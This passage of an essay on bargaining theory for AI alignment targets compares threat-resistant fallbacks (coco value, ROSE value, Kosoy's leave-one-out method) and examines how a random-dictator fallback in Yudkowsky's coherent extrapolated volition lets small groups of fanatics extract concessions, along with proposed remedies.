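t₁ + (M − t₁ − t₂)/2 = M/2 + (t₁ − t₂)/2

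and player 2 gets M/2 − (t₁ − t₂)/2. The threats matter only through the difference between their payoffs. Player 1 wants this difference to be as large as possible and player 2 wants it to be as small as possible, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value v. Player 1 can secure an average difference of at least v, and player 2 can prevent her from getting more. Player 1 therefore ends up with M/2 + v/2 and player 2 with M/2 − v/2.

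Kalai and Kalai call this the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. If the largest joint total is 10 and the difference game is worth 4 to player 1, player 1 gets 5 + 2 = 7 and player 2 gets 5 − 2 = 3.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, illustrate it with two hot-dog vendors, here called Dana and Eli. Each chooses to sell at either the airport, which has 80 customers a day, or the beach, which has 200. Dana makes $3 per customer and Eli makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Their daily profits in dollars, with Dana's first, are as follows.

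| | Eli at the airport | Eli at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Dana at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Dana at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement they both go there and earn 400 in total. They could earn 680 if Eli went to the airport. In the difference game, both threaten to go to the beach, which puts Dana 200 ahead. The coco value gives each vendor half of the 680, then adds half of Dana's lead to Dana's share and subtracts it from Eli's. Dana gets 340 + 100 = 440 and Eli gets 340 − 100 = 240. To reach this split, Dana works at the beach and pays Eli 160 to work at the airport. If they could not pay each other, the Nash solution would have them alternate between the two places and earn averages of 420 and 140.

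Kalai and Kalai prove that only the coco value satisfies five axioms. First, the players' total is as large as possible. Second, if one player earns more than the other in every cell of the table, that player's value is larger. Third, adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to their value. Fourth, adding a strategy that only mixes two old ones changes neither player's value. Fifth, a player never loses by gaining a strategy. Kalai and Kalai think an arbiter should naturally want the fifth axiom, because people who reveal more options help to raise the total.

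In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) give axioms for a value that extends the idea to any number of players and accounts for their ability to threaten one another.

### The case against rewarding threats

The pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the coco value gives everyone a reason to invent worse ways of hurting others, even if nobody ever uses them. If a player gains an option that doesn't matter to her but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, the difference game becomes worth $1,000 more to her and her coco value rises by $500.

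The vendors can do this too. Suppose Dana buys a loudspeaker. Running it would cost Eli $60 a day wherever he stands and cost Dana almost nothing. The coco value moves from (440, 240) to about (470, 210), even though the loudspeaker doesn't increase sales and Dana never switches it on.

Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom that an extra strategy never hurts. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel, through no fault of her own, does well because any sensible opponent swerves. If she gains a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that she sometimes swerve, so the extra option makes her worse off. The proof of the coco value starts from what a player would get if the threat were her only option. Diffractor argues that one might well pay someone whom circumstances force to do harm without being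 willing to pay someone who chooses to do harm and could do something else.

The proposed remedy is a "kinder" fallback, in which each player does what is best for themselves given what the other would do, so neither would regret their choice if negotiations failed. The players then split the surplus over that fallback equally. The vendors' fallback is still for both to go to the beach, and they get (440, 240) with or without the loudspeaker, because running it would cost Dana a little and gain her nothing.

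Diffractor recommends using a correlated equilibrium as the fallback. Each player gets a suggested move from a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, and neither can gain by ignoring the suggestion. Such a fallback is easy to compute, but there are usually many correlated equilibria and no principled way to choose a fair one. For example, if Dana lost nothing by running the loudspeaker, a fallback in which she runs it would also be an equilibrium. The method is also hard to extend to more than two players, because what a group can earn depends on whether the people outside it are cooperating or fighting among themselves. Diffractor calls the result fairly dissatisfying and asks readers for alternatives.

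Some readers defended the coco value. One replied to the example of chicken that a driver with a steering wheel can still adopt a policy of going straight if bargaining breaks down. If she can commit to that policy and it gets her a better deal, it is as real as a missing steering wheel. The same reader worried that a kinder fallback would reward people for changing their preferences before they bargain, but called this a weak argument because neither method makes people report honestly. Another reader thought that threats seem ugly because of empathy, which people's utility functions already include, and morality, which reflects agreements that people have already made and don't want to reopen. This defence is less help to people who are not yet born, because they have made no agreements and must rely on the empathy of others.

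A simpler fallback would be whatever really happens when bargaining fails. The reader who defended the coco value also suggested this, but noted that nobody observes the conflicts that people avoid. One could base the fallback on negotiations that did break down, if there have been enough of them.

### The ROSE point

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. One player moves first, expecting the second to choose the reply that is best for the second player. The first player can pay the second just enough to do something better for both instead. The second player can then make a counteroffer, giving the first player exactly what she would have extracted and keeping whatever more the two can earn together. The ROSE value averages each player's payoff over the two possible orders.

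If Dana moves first, she goes to the beach. Eli's best reply is to join her and earn 100, so she pays him enough to end up with 100 if he goes to the airport instead, which leaves her with 580. If Eli moves first, he goes to the beach. Dana could earn 300 by joining him, but together they would earn 440 if she went to the airport, so he could make sure she still got 300 and keep 140. Dana instead guarantees him 140 for going to the airport himself, which leaves her with 540. Averaged over the two orders, Dana gets 560 and Eli gets 120.

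The loudspeaker doesn't affect this result. It lowers Eli's profit by $60 at either place, so it reduces the joint total and the amount Dana has to leave him equally. But Eli gets only half of what he would get under the coco value, so resisting threats does not necessarily help the weaker party.

Conditional threats still work to some extent. Suppose Dana can wreck Eli's cart at no cost to herself, but only if he comes to the beach. His best reply is then to go to the airport, where he earns 80, so she gets 600 instead of 580 when she moves first. Her ROSE value rises from 560 to 570, however much the cart is worth. Under the coco value, a threat to do $100 of damage raises her payoff from 440 to 490, and a threat of greater damage can raise it to 600. Diffractor expects that if both players perfected such threats, the result would be roughly a coin toss over who gets their way.

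The method also produces a solution, called a ROSE point, for bargains like the clinic's, where the users can't pay each other. The Nash solution equalizes the users' gains above the fallback, after converting one user's utility into the other's at the rate they could trade it at that outcome. A ROSE point instead equalizes how far each user falls short of their best outcome, converted in the same way. Each user's best outcome is the best they could get without pushing the other below the fallback.

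In the original clinic example, the ROSE point gives user 1 a share of 0.556, compared with 0.667 under the Nash solution. If a breakdown would impose a penalty on user 2 equal to the value he places on having the whole night, user 1's share under the Nash solution rises to 0.889. The ROSE point stays at 0.556 because the penalty does not change either user's best outcome. Giving user 1 a standing claim to a quarter of the night raises user 1's share at the ROSE point to 0.667, because user 2 can no longer get the whole night.

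A ROSE point is always at least as good for both users as letting a coin toss decide which of them gets their way, if the loser can still walk away. The Nash solution guarantees this only if the winner would leave the loser nothing. However, some bargains have several ROSE points. Diffractor suggests bargaining again to choose among them, since each round leaves less to argue about.

Larger groups were harder to handle. Diffractor illustrates the problem with a house meeting where one member is a bomb that will explode unless someone gives it a dollar. An early version of the method assigned the bomb less than it could get by exploding, so it would explode. The final version guarantees every player at least as much as they can secure alone, though this guarantee does little for a player who can secure nothing alone.

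### Leaving out one person at a time

Kosoy instead looked for a fallback that does not depend on what people could do to each other. She wanted to define the social optimum given everyone's utility functions, and the usual fallbacks seemed unsuitable to her.

One such fallback is the maximin payoff, the most a person can secure whatever everybody else does. In a large society, Alice's maximin payoff is what she could get if everyone else tried to make her life as bad as possible. Kosoy called this an unhealthy and unnatural starting point. A commenter replied that such a low baseline would make people more willing to accept improvements, and that no bargain could leave anyone below it. Kosoy answered that people can hardly survive alone, so not existing is usually at least as good for them as their maximin payoff, and sometimes far better.

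Another possible fallback is a world with no humans. It fails if even one person prefers it to every alternative, because it would then count as the optimum. Extinction has the same problem as a fallback in the bargain at an AI's launch.

Kosoy's alternative defines a group's social optimum using the optima of smaller groups. For one person, the social optimum is whatever that person likes best. For a larger group, the method finds the social optimum that the remaining members would have if each member in turn were removed. Each person's fallback is the lowest payoff they would get in any of these optima. The social optimum for the full group is then the Nash solution with those fallbacks.

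The lowest payoff usually comes from the case in which the person themselves is missing. If that case alone defined the fallbacks, each person's fallback would come from a different hypothetical world, and there might be no single outcome that matches all of them. Suppose two friends, Alice and Bob, each try to give the other the only seat in a lifeboat. Each gets a utility of 1 if the other is saved, 0.2 if they themselves are saved, and 0 if the seat stays empty. If Alice were missing, Bob would take the seat and her utility would be 1. Likewise, Bob's utility would be 1 if he were missing. But no outcome gives both of them 1, because their utilities never add up to more than 1.2. Taking the lowest payoff lowers both fallbacks to 0.2, and the Nash solution is then a coin toss worth 0.6 to each.

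Using the minimum prevents this problem in general. Each person's fallback is the lowest of their payoffs across several outcomes, including the optimum with any one person missing. Any such optimum therefore gives everyone at least their fallback, so at least one possible outcome is acceptable to the whole group.

The method requires no money and treats everyone the same way. Kosoy also believed that threats could not affect it, since its definition does not refer to a fight or to what people would do in one.

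### One person who wants nobody to exist

Her first example has n selfish people and one spiteful person who wants nobody to exist. An outcome specifies who exists. Each selfish person gets a utility of 1 if they exist and 0 otherwise, and the spiteful person gets −1 for each person who exists.

Removing a selfish person gives that person 0, so each selfish fallback is 0. Removing the spiteful person leaves a group whose members can all exist without conflict, so the spiteful fallback is −n. If each selfish person exists with probability p, the spiteful person's gain over that fallback is n − np. The Nash solution maximizes

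pⁿ × (n − np)

Setting the derivative to zero gives n(1 − p) = p, so p = n/(n + 1). Ten selfish people would each exist with probability 0.91. The expected loss is less than one person, however large the group.

By our own calculation, the method copes much less well with several spiteful people. If there are two, removing one leaves a group that still contains the other, and that group has already settled for a survival probability of n/(n + 1). The second spiteful person bargains from that lower point. With m of them, the probability becomes

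n/(n + 1) × n/(n + 2) × … × n/(n + m)

With ten selfish people, the probability falls from 0.91 when there is one spiteful person to 0.76 with two and 0.58 with three. A thousand spiteful people among a million selfish ones would reduce it to 0.61. If the method instead left out all thousand at once when setting their fallback, the probability would be 0.999. Leaving out one person at a time therefore protects well against a single spiteful person but poorly against a small group of them.

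### Checking the example with altruists

Kosoy's second example replaces the selfish people with altruists, each of whom has a utility equal to the number of altruists who exist. She states that the expected number is n(1 − 1/(n + 1)!), where (n + 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n + 1. For two altruists, this gives 2 × (1 − 1/6), or about 1.67. Whether the formula is right depends on what it means to remove someone.

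Suppose first that removed people may still exist but the procedure stops consulting them. If it consults only the spiteful person, nobody exists. If it also consults one altruist, that altruist wants both altruists to exist. Let v be the expected number of altruists who exist. The Nash solution maximizes v(2 − v), which gives v = 1. When the procedure consults both altruists, each therefore has a fallback of 1. The solution then maximizes (v − 1)²(2 − v), which gives v = 5/3, or 1.67. In general, consulting the kth altruist divides the expected number of missing altruists by k + 1. That number starts at n, so after all n altruists are consulted it is n/(n + 1)!, which matches Kosoy's formula.

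Her main definition, however, uses worlds in which the removed person does not exist. Removing one altruist leaves only one who could exist, so the Nash solution maximizes v(1 − v), which gives v = 1/2. The fallback for the full group is therefore 1/2 instead of 1. Maximizing (v − 1/2)²(2 − v) then gives v = 1.5.

The table below shows the expected number who exist under each reading. We calculated the two columns for altruists and the discrepancy between them ourselves.

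| Size of group, apart from the spiteful person | Selfish people | Altruists, if removal means not existing | Altruists, if removal means not being consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 9.90 | 10.00 |

Kosoy's formula thus belongs to a variant of the method she described separately, in which an AI optimizes for a subset of the people. Her qualitative point holds either way, because altruists do better than selfish people in any group of two or more. The selfish example also gives the same result under both readings, since a selfish person whom nobody consults still gets 0.

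### What someone who can't make threats gets

Suppose Alice controls a supply worth 10 to whoever has it. Carol will be born later and can't do anything for herself, but a trustee bargains on her behalf, and both sides can make binding payments. Not existing counts as 0 for both of them, which is a debatable assumption. In the second column, Alice can also make Carol worse off by 6 with negligible loss to herself.

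| Method | Payoffs to Alice and Carol | Payoffs if Alice can also cost Carol 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coco value | 10, 0 | 13, −3 |
| Kinder fallback | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| ROSE value | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Leaving out one person at a time | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

The coco value guarantees Carol only that she does at least as well as she would if Alice tried to harm her as much as possible. Carol would have to pay Alice 3 to be left alone, and since she has no money yet, she would inherit this as a debt. The kinder fallback guarantees Carol what she would get if Alice acted only in her own interest. The ROSE value also removes the reward for this kind of threat. But both methods start with Alice controlling the supply, so Carol gets nothing unless she can use it better than Alice can.

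Kosoy's method divides the supply equally because it disregards who holds it. The method sets Alice's fallback by considering a world without her, where her control of the supply is worth nothing to her. This gives Carol more than a promise to ignore threats would, but only if the procedure counts her as a member of the group. Kosoy's bargain at an AI's launch leaves her out, so it gives her no fallback and no guarantee.

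### Imagining people away

One commenter was uneasy that the method's calculations include worlds from which particular people have vanished. The commenter wrote that disregarding people whose preferences conflict with everyone else's might be elegant in theory but would be horrific if applied to real people. Kosoy replied that the method considers such worlds but would choose one only if enough people wanted that strongly enough. She agreed that a better system might discount preferences about how other people should live, which is what denosing does.

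The variant in which the procedure stops consulting people doesn't require imagining that they don't exist, but Kosoy noted that it allows fallbacks worse than death. Suppose Alice gets 1 from a good life and 2 more if Bob's life is bad. Bob gets 1 from a good life and −10 from a bad one, and he wishes Alice well. If removing someone means they don't exist, both fallbacks are 0, and the Nash solution gives both good lives.

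If removal means not being consulted, Bob's fallback is −10, his utility if Alice decided alone. Alice's is 1, because Bob would treat her well. The Nash solution now maximizes 2p × 11(1 − p), where p is the probability that Bob's life is bad, which gives p = 1/2. Bob's expected utility is −4.5, so he would be better off not existing. His goodwill towards Alice has weakened his bargaining position by raising her fallback.

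Kosoy defended the variant by arguing that it still gives nobody an incentive to harm people. Alice harms Bob in this example only because she wants to. But the procedure can't distinguish real hatred from pretended hatred. If the two have equal means and can pay each other, Alice could falsely claim to hate Bob and collect 5.5 from him for leaving him alone.

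## A parliament of all living humans with a random dictator as fallback

Another way to keep wealth from affecting the fallback is to give everyone an equal chance of deciding everything. Kosoy mentioned this random-dictator fallback as an alternative to extinction. It is also part of Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a better-known proposal for an AI that serves every living person.

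*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had become the people they wish they were. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His extrapolated volition, meaning what he would want if he knew this, is box B. The AI would work out everyone's extrapolated volition and act where they agree.

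People may still disagree about many things after this correction, and Yudkowsky did not want a majority vote to settle them. He thought a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. He also thought that ruling out a narrow range of futures should take less agreement than steering everyone into such a range. But he was still revising these rules while he wrote, and came to doubt that the AI should start with them. If the first version of the AI required compromise on everything, people who wanted to drop that requirement would have to compromise on how to drop it.

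Yudkowsky's 2016 Arbital page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a helper who can bring only one kind of juice to two people. It says the helper should bring a kind they both like. If there isn't one, the helper should find a kind that one person likes and the other doesn't mind much, and decide who gets their way by a coin toss or something similar. For disagreements among billions of people, the page suggests a parliament.

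### Delegates who expect a lottery

Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, had proposed this parliament for a single person who doesn't know which moral theory is true. He pointed out that such a person can't simply maximize expected utility, because many moral theories reject that way of deciding. The person instead imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour a version based on proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.

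In Yudkowsky's version, the delegates represent the extrapolated wishes of living people instead of moral theories. Cederborg (2023) explains in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the delegates have to negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote, although no lottery takes place. If they expected the larger side to win, any cohesive majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

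Expecting a lottery gives the majority a reason to make concessions. Suppose 90% of people want plan A and 10% want plan B, and the minority objects to plan A mainly because it lets people hurt animals. Each plan is worth 1 to its supporters and 0 to its opponents. Adding a ban on hurting animals to plan A would make it worth 0.98 to the majority and 0.8 to the minority. A majority vote would choose plan A without the ban. The lottery would be worth 0.9 to the majority and 0.1 to the minority, so all the delegates prefer plan A with the ban to the lottery. Arbital gives protection for animals as an example of what a small group with strong views could obtain without seizing control of the AI.

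In bargaining terms, the random dictator sets the disagreement point, so everyone is guaranteed at least the value of that lottery. This guarantee is good if the worst a winner would do is leave the others with nothing, but some winners might do worse.

### What one percent of the participants can demand

Cederborg imagines a tiny number of fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt the heretics as much as possible. The fanatics are not bluffing to get a better deal. Their delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless the heretics' delegates join them in voting for a lesser one. All delegates have to reason as if even a few votes might decide the outcome, so the heretics' delegates will join if a large chance of the lesser punishment is better for the heretics than a small chance of the maximum. The lesser punishment can still be horrific, because it only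 has to be much milder than the worst thing a very capable AI could devise.

Yudkowsky gave a numerical example of this in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023. Suppose 1% of people, whom he calls trolls, would create a hell worth −100 to each ordinary person, and the other 99% would create a heaven worth +1 to each ordinary person. The lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to an ordinary person. An empty future is worth 0, so ordinary people's delegates would accept one to avoid the lottery. The trolls can therefore demand every resource in return for doing no harm.

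With these numbers, the trolls have only just enough leverage. If they were 0.5% of the population, the lottery would be worth about 0.5 to an ordinary person, whose delegate would refuse an empty future. But fewer trolls are needed if the hell is worse. If it is a thousand times as bad as the heaven is good, about 0.1% of the population is enough. Having few trolls is therefore little protection if the AI can always come up with a worse hell.

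People don't necessarily end up with the worst outcome they would accept, and the result also depends on the bargaining rule. Suppose the trolls value a hell and harmless control of all resources equally, at 1, and a heaven at 0. If they take a share r of the resources and leave everyone else in peace, they get r and ordinary people get 1 − r. The lottery gives the trolls an expected value of 0.01. If the hell is h times as bad as the heaven is good, the lottery gives ordinary people 0.99 − 0.01h. The Nash solution maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the lottery, and 99 of every 100 factors in that product belong to ordinary people. It therefore gives the trolls a share of 0.01 + 0.0001h, capped at all the resources.

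| How many times as bad the hell is | Ordinary person's fallback | Trolls' share, Nash | Trolls' share, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hell possible | 0.99 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 2% | 51% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 11% | 91% |
| 9,900 | −98.01 | 100% | 99% |

With Yudkowsky's numbers, the Nash solution doubles the trolls' share from 1% to 2%. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which ignores how many people are on each side, gives them half of everything. Ignoring group size suited Kosoy's case of one person with many enemies. Here the majority has a few enemies, and the Nash solution protects the majority better unless the possible hell is extremely bad.

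Neither rule helps if the trolls care only about harm, so that every gain for ordinary people is an equal loss for the trolls. No outcome is then better than the lottery for one side without being worse for the other, so ordinary people get what the lottery is worth to them. That is −9.01 if the hell is a thousand times as bad as the heaven is good. If the fallback were extinction, they would be guaranteed at least 0.

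In his note, Yudkowsky agreed that Cederborg had given more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who can't reliably see this problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

The problem also occurs in small groups. A later comment on Cederborg's post gave the example of five people, one of them a sadist, choosing between cake and spanking. When each has a one-in-five chance of deciding, the other four will give up the cake to avoid the lottery if a spanking is more than four times as bad as the cake is good.

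### Fallbacks for moral theories that bargain

Cederborg does not object to the lottery when one person uses it to deal with moral uncertainty. Moral theories disagree about what is good, but few of them value an outcome because another theory condemns it. Choosing a fallback for the theories is still difficult.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and let the theories bargain directly. For two theories with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they choose the outcome that maximizes

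(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the values that the theories assign to the outcome and d₁ and d₂ are their values at the disagreement point. This is the Nash solution with unequal weights. Splitting a theory into two identical copies that share its probability doesn't change the result.

The negotiation between theories is only a metaphor, so no fact settles what would happen if it failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points and judge them by the decisions they produce. One is the random dictator, which picks one theory at random according to the theories' probabilities. Another is the "anti-utopia" point, which gives each theory the lowest value it could get from any available option. A third comes from outside the bargain, such as the result of doing nothing.

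These choices would matter a great deal in the troll example. If the disagreement point gives each side its worst available outcome, ordinary people start from the hell and the trolls from the heaven. When the hell is 100 times as bad as the heaven is good, the Nash solution gives the trolls everything. If the fallback is instead to do nothing, which is worth 0 to everyone, the trolls get 1%.

A narrower version of the anti-utopia point considers only Pareto efficient options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt support it with the example of a grant-maker choosing among three serious applications. A fourth applicant proposes injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals, which no plausible theory would recommend. This proposal should not affect the choice among the other three, but it could if it lowered a theory's worst available value. In the troll example, the narrower version also reduces the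 trolls' share to 1%, because the trolls would be just as happy with the resources, so the hell isn't efficient. But if they prefer the hell even slightly, it becomes efficient and they get everything again.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found a similar problem among moral theories. A theory with only a 1% probability can determine the decision if the fallback is far worse for its rival but not much worse for the unlikely theory itself. They consider this a possible form of fanaticism, though they aren't certain that fanaticism is always a mistake.

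They also show that the result depends on how many decisions the theories bargain over at once. In their example, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of extinction. She gives equal probability to two theories, which assign the following values.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reducing extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
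| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, Jenny tosses a coin for each, and the expected value is 0 for both theories. If they bargain over both decisions together, each theory gives way on the one that matters less to it. Jenny lets the two people die and reduces the risk of extinction, which is worth 9 to each theory. The larger bargain is better here, but nobody can consider every future decision at once, and any smaller grouping is somewhat arbitrary. Cederborg has a different reason for avoiding separate votes, which is that they could give an AI circular preferences like those that majority voting gave the three doctors. The delegates in his version of the parliament therefore hold a single vote on which AI should take over.

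Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one way of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, an approach that weights each theory's values by the theory's probability and adds them up. One reason is Jenny's case. Another is the case of a donor who divides a fixed sum between two causes. If each theory values every pound given to its own cause equally, the Nash solution may favour splitting the money, but it treats a weighted coin toss for the whole sum as equally good. They doubt that people who like to split their donations would agree.

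Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, reaches the opposite conclusion about AI systems that serve people with different moral views. He argues that both voting parliaments and maximizing expected choiceworthiness can miss attractive compromises, and proposes basing AI's target on bargaining theory instead. Suppose 60% of people want to spend a budget on one cause and 40% on another, and each side values every pound spent on its own cause equally. A majority vote gives the first cause the whole budget. Maximizing the weighted sum does the same if both sides' values are on the same scale. The Nash solution splits the budget 60 to 40 if the fallback is spending nothing. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, likewise find proportional splitting intuitively attractive for many donations.

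The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different conflicts. If an AI ignores 40% of the population, those people have a complaint, whereas a donor who ignores a moral theory she thinks is 40% likely does not deprive anyone of a share of the money just by doing so. But Lloyd's approach still needs a fallback, and the troll example shows that a badly chosen one can make bargaining worse for almost everyone than a majority vote.

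### Counting only some preferences about other people

Cederborg's own remedy is to restrict which preferences count. The AI would count a preference about any person only if it amounts to concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of its being counted.

The rule would remove both the fanatics' leverage and their wish to punish heretics. In Yudkowsky's example, if a troll who wins the lottery can only take the resources, the lottery is worth 0.99 to an ordinary person instead of −0.01.

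Cederborg traces the original problem to a lack of individual control. If an AI does what a group of billions wants, Steve has practically no influence over which preferences about him it adopts. Cederborg thinks this makes any such AI extremely dangerous for an individual, however it combines the group's preferences. His rule gives each person a special say over preferences about themselves, so an AI that follows it no longer simply does what the group wants.

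Kosoy's denosing removes both kindness and hatred from the first round of bargaining. Cederborg's rule keeps the kindness, so the AI has to decide what counts as concern for well-being. A fanatic may sincerely believe that pain will save Steve's soul, for example. Cederborg says that any common-sense reading of the rule would prevent the outcome in his thought experiment, and such a reading would probably exclude this belief too. Milder paternalism is harder to exclude. If people want to stop Steve from drinking because they care about his health, the rule counts their preference even if he objects.

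The rule protects only the people whose preferences the AI starts from. Carol, who will be born later, isn't one of them, so hostile preferences about her would still count. Extending the rule to her would be fairly easy in one respect, because an AI can recognize concern for her well-being before she exists, but it could only guess what else she would approve of.

### Requiring that nobody loses

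A researcher known as Davidad suggested keeping the lottery but limiting what the winner can choose. The winner could pick only a Pareto improvement on a world without superintelligence, meaning an outcome that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. The winner could not hurt heretics, because that would leave them worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

In 2025, Cederborg argued that one punitive person could leave the winner with no outcomes to choose from. Suppose Bob thinks that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and would rather have no such AI than let one that neglects this duty determine the world's fate. Dave is a heretic who would rather have no such AI than be punished by it. Every outcome with the AI is then worse for at least one of them than having no AI, so none is a Pareto improvement.

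A commenter doubted that this would happen and gave an example in which ten people each have one cake and the AI can make twenty more. Nine are heretics who want cake. The tenth is a fanatic who likes cake but loses one unit of utility for each cake a heretic receives. Giving one new cake to each heretic and eleven to the fanatic makes every heretic better off by 1 and the fanatic by 11 − 9 = 2. The commenter added that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, so enough benefit to themselves would probably outweigh most people's spite.

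Cederborg replied that no amount of cake would make the AI ethical in Bob's eyes, because Bob cares about who determines the world's fate. Cederborg thinks each part of this attitude is common. Many people believe that some failures to act are unforgivable, that wrongdoers deserve punishment, or that it matters in itself who is in charge. Only one person among billions has to combine these views as firmly as Bob does.

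The commenter estimated a 20% chance that such people would rule out every Pareto improvement. The commenter suggested that these people's views might change when the AI extrapolates their wishes, or that the delegates might find a way around those views, such as creating an AI that is unable to punish anyone. Cederborg answered that Bob would also object to creating such an AI, because that would be another way of failing to punish, and that even clever delegates can't find an acceptable outcome if none exists.

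The commenter accepted the argument as applied to Davidad's fallback and proposed a different fallback, in which the AI exists but does nothing. Bob could then no longer object to an outcome merely because it involves the AI. Cederborg imagined a second Bob, who regards an AI as a moral agent only once it acts. He is content with an AI that never acts, but objects as soon as it helps someone without punishing heretics. The commenter found this second Bob much less convincing than the first.

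Making the fallback worse doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Cederborg describes a fallback in which everyone feels as if they are on fire, and two extremists who each want heretics to suffer. If the two follow incompatible religions and each regards everyone outside their own as a heretic, any relief for anybody is unacceptable to at least one of them.

Economists usually ignore such people when they call a policy a Pareto improvement. Cederborg points out that ignoring them works in an argument about taxes, but not if an AI gives every person a real veto. Kosoy had the same difficulty with users who prefer extinction to every other outcome. By the end of the exchange, the commenter was also considering ways to disregard preferences for other people's suffering, which is close to Cederborg's rule.

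### A veto for the people who build the AI

The Arbital page addresses a different fear, that most people might be selfish even after the AI has extrapolated their wishes. Suppose 90% of people would approve of a world in which they have rights but are allowed to create and hurt artificial people, and would enjoy this so much that the other 10% couldn't stop them even in a parliament with a lottery. The page suggests this safeguard.

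1. The AI works out what everyone's extrapolated wishes recommend.
2. It works out the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. These can approve or reject the first result, but they can't amend it.
3. If they reject it, the AI repeats the first step without the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if given unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolated wishes then approve or reject this second result.
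4. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely, and people reconsider or follow a plan they have agreed on beforehand.

The safeguard is designed to keep the veto from giving the contributors bargaining power. In the first step, the AI ignores the possibility that the contributors might reject the result. In the second, it ignores the possibility that rejecting the result would lead to something they like better. The contributors are supposed to judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

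The page defends the filter in the third step as a kind of poetic justice, because people who think it is acceptable to act without regard for others have no grounds to complain when others exclude them. The filter would probably remove Cederborg's fanatics too, if the contributors reject the first result. They would have good reason to reject it if most of them are heretics.

This safeguard gives the contributors more protection than anyone else gets. In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that programmers do not deserve a larger vote than other people. The veto lets the contributors stop a future that everyone else wants, though it doesn't let them direct the future. The page's reply is that fairness doesn't require people to let others turn their own power against them.

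The contributors might also reject a good future because it shocks them. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to be something the ancient Greeks could have used without forcing their own values on later generations. If Greek programmers had looked at the result before launching the AI, the absence of glorious deaths in battle might have horrified them. Using the contributors' extrapolated wishes reduces this risk, because those wishes should no longer reflect such values. The page also considers letting one volunteer inspect the result and answer only yes or no. The volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off after a no, so that the programmers learn nothing that could tempt them to change the result.

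The artificial people in the example are future users who have no delegates. The veto protects them only if the contributors care about them. If the contributors share the majority's tastes, they will approve the first result.

### Who gets a delegate

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for including every living human and no one else. He considers adding other mammals, but people could be wrong to think that animals matter morally, and animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange. If people would care about animals after enough thought, people's extrapolated wishes will protect animals. Animals also can't support or oppose the project.

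He admits that some of these reasons don't apply to people who have died. Their wishes would probably be much like ours, and some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to the project. He argues that "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, a choice that people can settle on because it stands out. It includes everyone in the current political process, and the dead can't complain about being left out. If most people's extrapolated wishes favour including the dead, the AI can add them later.

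Young children and isolated tribes can't complain effectively either, but the Arbital page includes them. It argues that ignoring powerless living people seems much worse than ignoring the dead, that their relatives might take offence, that including them keeps the boundary simple, and that they will be present in the future the AI shapes. This last reason applies at least as strongly to people who are not yet born, and many of them will have living relatives who care about them. Of these reasons, only the simple boundary clearly counts against including the unborn, which leaves a gap similar to the one in Kosoy's argument from consent.

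Yudkowsky thought future people mattered. In 2004, he wrote that trillions of lives or more might depend on the choice, far more than the six billion people then alive. But he thought some key decisions should be made by the living, who would create later minds or become them, and that later generations should be able to rethink those decisions. CEV also tries to anticipate how people's moral views would improve. This could keep the living from imposing their mistakes on their descendants, but it doesn't give the descendants a share. Extrapolating living people's wishes also won't help if they would still put their own interests first after thinking everything through.

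A commenter on the Arbital page disputes that "everyone alive" stands out. In the commenter's view, people could argue just as well for weighting everyone by their current influence, or for giving equal weight to all humans who have ever lived or to every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate. Someone with many children might want to give weight to the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter thought none of these choices was obvious enough to end the argument.

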